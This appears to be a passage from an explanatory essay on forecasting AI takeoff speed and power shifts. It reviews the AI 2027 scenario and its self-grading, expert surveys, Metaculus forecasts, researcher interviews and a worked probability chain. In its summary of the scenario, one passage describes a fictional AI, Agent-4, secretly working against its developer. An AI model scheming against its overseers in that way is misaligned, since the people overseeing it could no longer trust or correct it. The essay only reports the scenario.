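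By August, AI has sped up OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25-fold and DeepCent's tenfold. DeepCent is two months behind and short of chips, because China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power and American companies have 70%. China has an obvious interest in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere. The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan.

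In the scenario, about half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from growth in computing power. Making algorithm research 25 times as fast therefore makes AI as a whole improve about 13 times as fast, so a two-month lead equals a little over two years of progress at the normal pace. American officials in the story worry that a six-month lead might leave an opponent defenceless against hacking.

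In September, researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against OpenBrain. A whistleblower tells the press in October, and the government joins a committee that oversees the company. The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it keeps racing.

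Up to that point, the scenario includes a jump in capability but neither of the other two steps. Officials fear that a lead will turn into dominance, but it hasn't yet. The American government has tightened its hold on the leading company, and no state has collapsed.

### The authors' own grade

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The result depends on how the predictions are weighted, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Grouping the predictions by subject gave 58 to 66%, whereas counting each one equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI Futures Project later put the pace at 70 to 90%.

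AI 2027's largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but its authors later found that the top American companies were within about two months of one another. A narrower lead makes it harder for any one company to dominate, even if capability rises as fast as the scenario predicts.

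The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. METR's October assessment of Anthropic implies that AI had already raised the pace there to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level. METR's estimate is very uncertain and measures improvement in models, not research on algorithms alone, but it suggests that the scenario was fairly close for at least one company.

The authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. In early 2026 they still thought AI progress since publication had been slower than they expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. The project's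 next update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

### What the early years can't show

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this gives mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both calculations assume that the patterns seen before automation continue after it.

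That assumption is weak because progress depends on different things once AI does most of the research. Until then, it depends largely on how fast companies add chips and people. Afterwards, it depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Two forecasters could agree on every benchmark score and chip purchase up to the day of full automation and still disagree about whether AI researchers will improve that fast. In the growth model of automated research, this can determine whether the same gain in software efficiency takes 15 months or 57.

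In its AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project says that its forecast is substantially better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after that. It says the improvement it describes during 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, which would mean it takes anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

AI Futures Project published a more careful model, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. In this model, takeoff depends mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. If only taste improved after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last in the median case, though doublings would get faster in 38% of the simulations. The model also includes growth in computing power, so takeoff can still be quick when better taste alone would not sustain an acceleration.

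With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows an automated coder within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip development and the wider economy. He also thinks researchers with plenty of AI labour could turn to work that needs less computing power. His median estimate for the length of takeoff is about two years, and Kokotajlo's is about one. Both helped write the best-known fast scenario, yet they see a substantial chance that takeoff will last several years.

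The new model also put the superhuman coder about five years later than one version of the old model had. About two of those years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had also overlooked that software progress gets harder, and it contained a programming error. Slower progress than expected on METR's tests accounted for only about seven months of the change, less than fixing the model's errors did.

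Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about whether an earlier takeoff would also be faster. In Lifland's simulations it tends to be, because settings that give AI a strong effect on research bring automation forward and also speed up the progress that follows. Kokotajlo suspects that takeoff could be faster if automation came late, because companies would by then have accumulated enormous numbers of chips, and AI that reached that point with inefficient methods would have a lot of room to improve.

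### Surveys and panels

Larger groups of forecasters mostly give dates for AGI, and they define it differently. In 2023, AI Impacts asked thousands of published AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task and when all occupations would be fully automatable. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median answer to the first question was 2047, down from 2060 in a survey a year earlier, and the median answer to the second fell from 2164 to 2116.

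The 69-year gap between the two answers is hard to justify. Machines that beat humans at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues say the later date also requires employers to deploy the machines, but the wording the AI Futures Project quotes only requires that the occupations could be automated. The answers also shift by 10 to 15 years depending on whether researchers name a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. Many of them probably had no settled forecast before being asked.

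The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records on shorter-range questions. It counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median forecast for the year they agree is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

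Those years are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Together, the panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the experts' overall median would be later than 2050. Quoting the year without the condition would overstate the panel's confidence.

By July 2026, about 1,800 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had forecast when the first "weakly general" AI would arrive, and about 1,900 had forecast when the first general AI system would. The stronger standard, for a general AI system, includes a robotics test. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on Metaculus's questions had fallen from about 50 years away to about five by 2025.

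| Forecast | What has to happen | Who answered | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | Thousands of AI researchers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | All occupations become fully automatable | Thousands of AI researchers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
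| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same | Superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First weakly general AI | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |

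None of these dates measures the speed of a takeoff. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, but both milestones fall short of superintelligence, and the gap between two medians isn't a forecast of the time between the two events.

Forecasts of takeoff itself are scarcer and describe different events, so the forecasters may disagree less or more than their numbers suggest. Lifland gives a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding. Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance of a software explosion that fits more than three years of progress into one, which could happen without producing superintelligence. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his economic test.

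### Interviews inside and outside the laboratories

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They asked for the researchers' reasons as well as their conclusions. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

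Most participants expected AI to become very good at coding first and then take over more of the research. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to this through steady improvement, while several academics saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that today's language models could produce an idea that changes the field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. Fifteen participants distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit.

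Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Many people therefore thought self-improvement was possible without being convinced that it would be explosive. One company researcher saw it as already happening gradually, rather than starting on the day somebody got it to work.

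The interviewers' definition of an intelligence explosion may have blurred this difference. They told participants that each generation of AI would build the next one faster, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". But in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so if each generation arrived faster than the last, growth would be faster than exponential. Two participants could have accepted this definition while one imagined today's trend continuing without human researchers and the other imagined a decade of progress in a month.

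Participants explained the divide between companies and universities partly by what each group sees. A former company researcher described seeing from the inside how fast capabilities improved, while arguments against further progress turned out to be false. Academics have seen decades of AI promises fail, and one participant said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked looking like a crackpot. Incentives and selection also matter, because companies gain from impressing investors and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Company researchers have better information about current models, but nobody has seen what happens after full automation.

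Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could greatly accelerate AI research, half expected companies to keep the models internal and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. The main argument for secrecy was that a release would help competitors, and the main argument against it was that a company that needs to raise billions of dollars a year has to show its investors growing revenue.

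When asked about risk, these researchers worried much more often that AI would advance too fast than that it would let one actor dominate. In 17 transcripts, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could adapt. Only six raised the concentration of power, although one of these feared that the first organisation to automate AI research would gain permanent control over AI's future.

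The sample is too small and too selective to measure opinion in the field. The team invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. One researcher developed the interview categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort some of the answers. The interviews took place before the AI gains of 2026, which may have changed some participants' minds.

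### Multiplying the three steps

A forecaster who gives a probability for a capability jump must still judge whether the resulting lead would convert into power and whether the old order would then collapse. The following invented numbers show how two forecasters might do this, one who expects a fast takeoff and one who is a gradualist. Each probability assumes that the previous steps have happened.

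| | Capability jump | Conversion, given a jump | Collapse, given both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who expects a fast takeoff | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Gradualist | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Gradualist who accepts the other's view of the jump | 70% | 5% | 10% | 0.35% |
| Gradualist who accepts the other's view of the conversion | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Gradualist who accepts the other's view of the collapse | 20% | 5% | 30% | 0.3% |

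The two forecasters' estimates differ most on the jump, by 50 percentage points, but their disagreement about the conversion affects the result more. Adopting the other forecaster's estimate for the conversion would multiply the gradualist's final probability by ten, compared with 3.5 for the jump. Because the probabilities in the chain are multiplied together, the effect of a disagreement depends on the ratio between the two estimates, which is largest where one forecaster thinks a step is nearly impossible.

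Published estimates of the probability of a fast takeoff range from about 30% to 60%, though they are only loosely comparable. Views also differ on whether a lead of months could defeat a nuclear-armed state. Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible if the intelligence explosion is rapid, while Weisiger can hardly imagine a rational government trying a disarming strike. Better evidence about takeoff speed would plausibly leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

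The balance of power could be overturned without a collapse. The chance of a jump followed by a successful conversion is 35% for the first forecaster and 1% for the gradualist. Each figure is several times that forecaster's chance for all three steps, so two people can agree that a power vacuum is unlikely and still disagree widely about whether one country would come to dominate.

The chance of both a jump and conversion is the chance of a jump multiplied by the chance of conversion given a jump. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a jump, a 50% chance of conversion if it happens and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. The chance of both is 20% times 50%, or 10%. Multiplying 20% by the overall chance of conversion, which is 12%, would wrongly give 2.4%.

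The final estimate also depends on the definition of "fast." Lifland's probability of a fast takeoff doubles from 30% to 60% when the limit moves from one year to three. A forecaster who adopted the three-year limit and left the other numbers alone would double the final estimate without any new evidence. The forecaster should also lower the probability that a fast takeoff overturns the balance of power, because many of the added cases give rivals two or three years to respond.

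The product also covers only one route to collapse. A government could come to depend on a single company's AI over a decade and then lose it, which would cause a power vacuum without any sudden jump in capability. Including that possibility could considerably raise a gradualist's overall estimate of a collapse, even if their estimate for the original chain of events stayed at 0.1%.

### Who has been right so far

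The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting more measurable progress in 2025 than occurred. The two groups were forecasting different things, so their opposite errors don't imply that the truth lies somewhere between them.

Forecasters can also be too optimistic about AI on one measure and too pessimistic on another, so whether they seem biased toward fast or slow progress depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that the group AI Digest ran, partly to track ideas like those in *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the revenue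 that leading AI companies earned.

Older forecasts have a mixed record. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence by 2010, then moved his date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds for 2028 since 2001. The AI Futures Project thinks these predictions, all based on comparing computers with the brain, hold up surprisingly well against what other people probably expected then. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's have yet to be tested. Tom Davidson's takeoff model originally gave 2040 for AGI, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

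This history is a reason to take early dates for AGI more seriously than most experts did a few years ago. It is much less useful for predicting takeoff speed, because the forecasters who did well were extending trends in computing power and test scores, and those trends might break when a takeoff begins. Forecasters also can't build a track record on takeoff speed, as weather forecasters can on rain, because there may be only one takeoff.

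Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected little evidence about takeoff speed over the following year. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the numbers in the model, and he trusted his group's model less on takeoff than on dates. He most wanted studies of how much AI speeds up coding, repeated every six months. He also worried that METR would have mostly stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. Outsiders might then be unable to tell whether AI progress had begun to accelerate.
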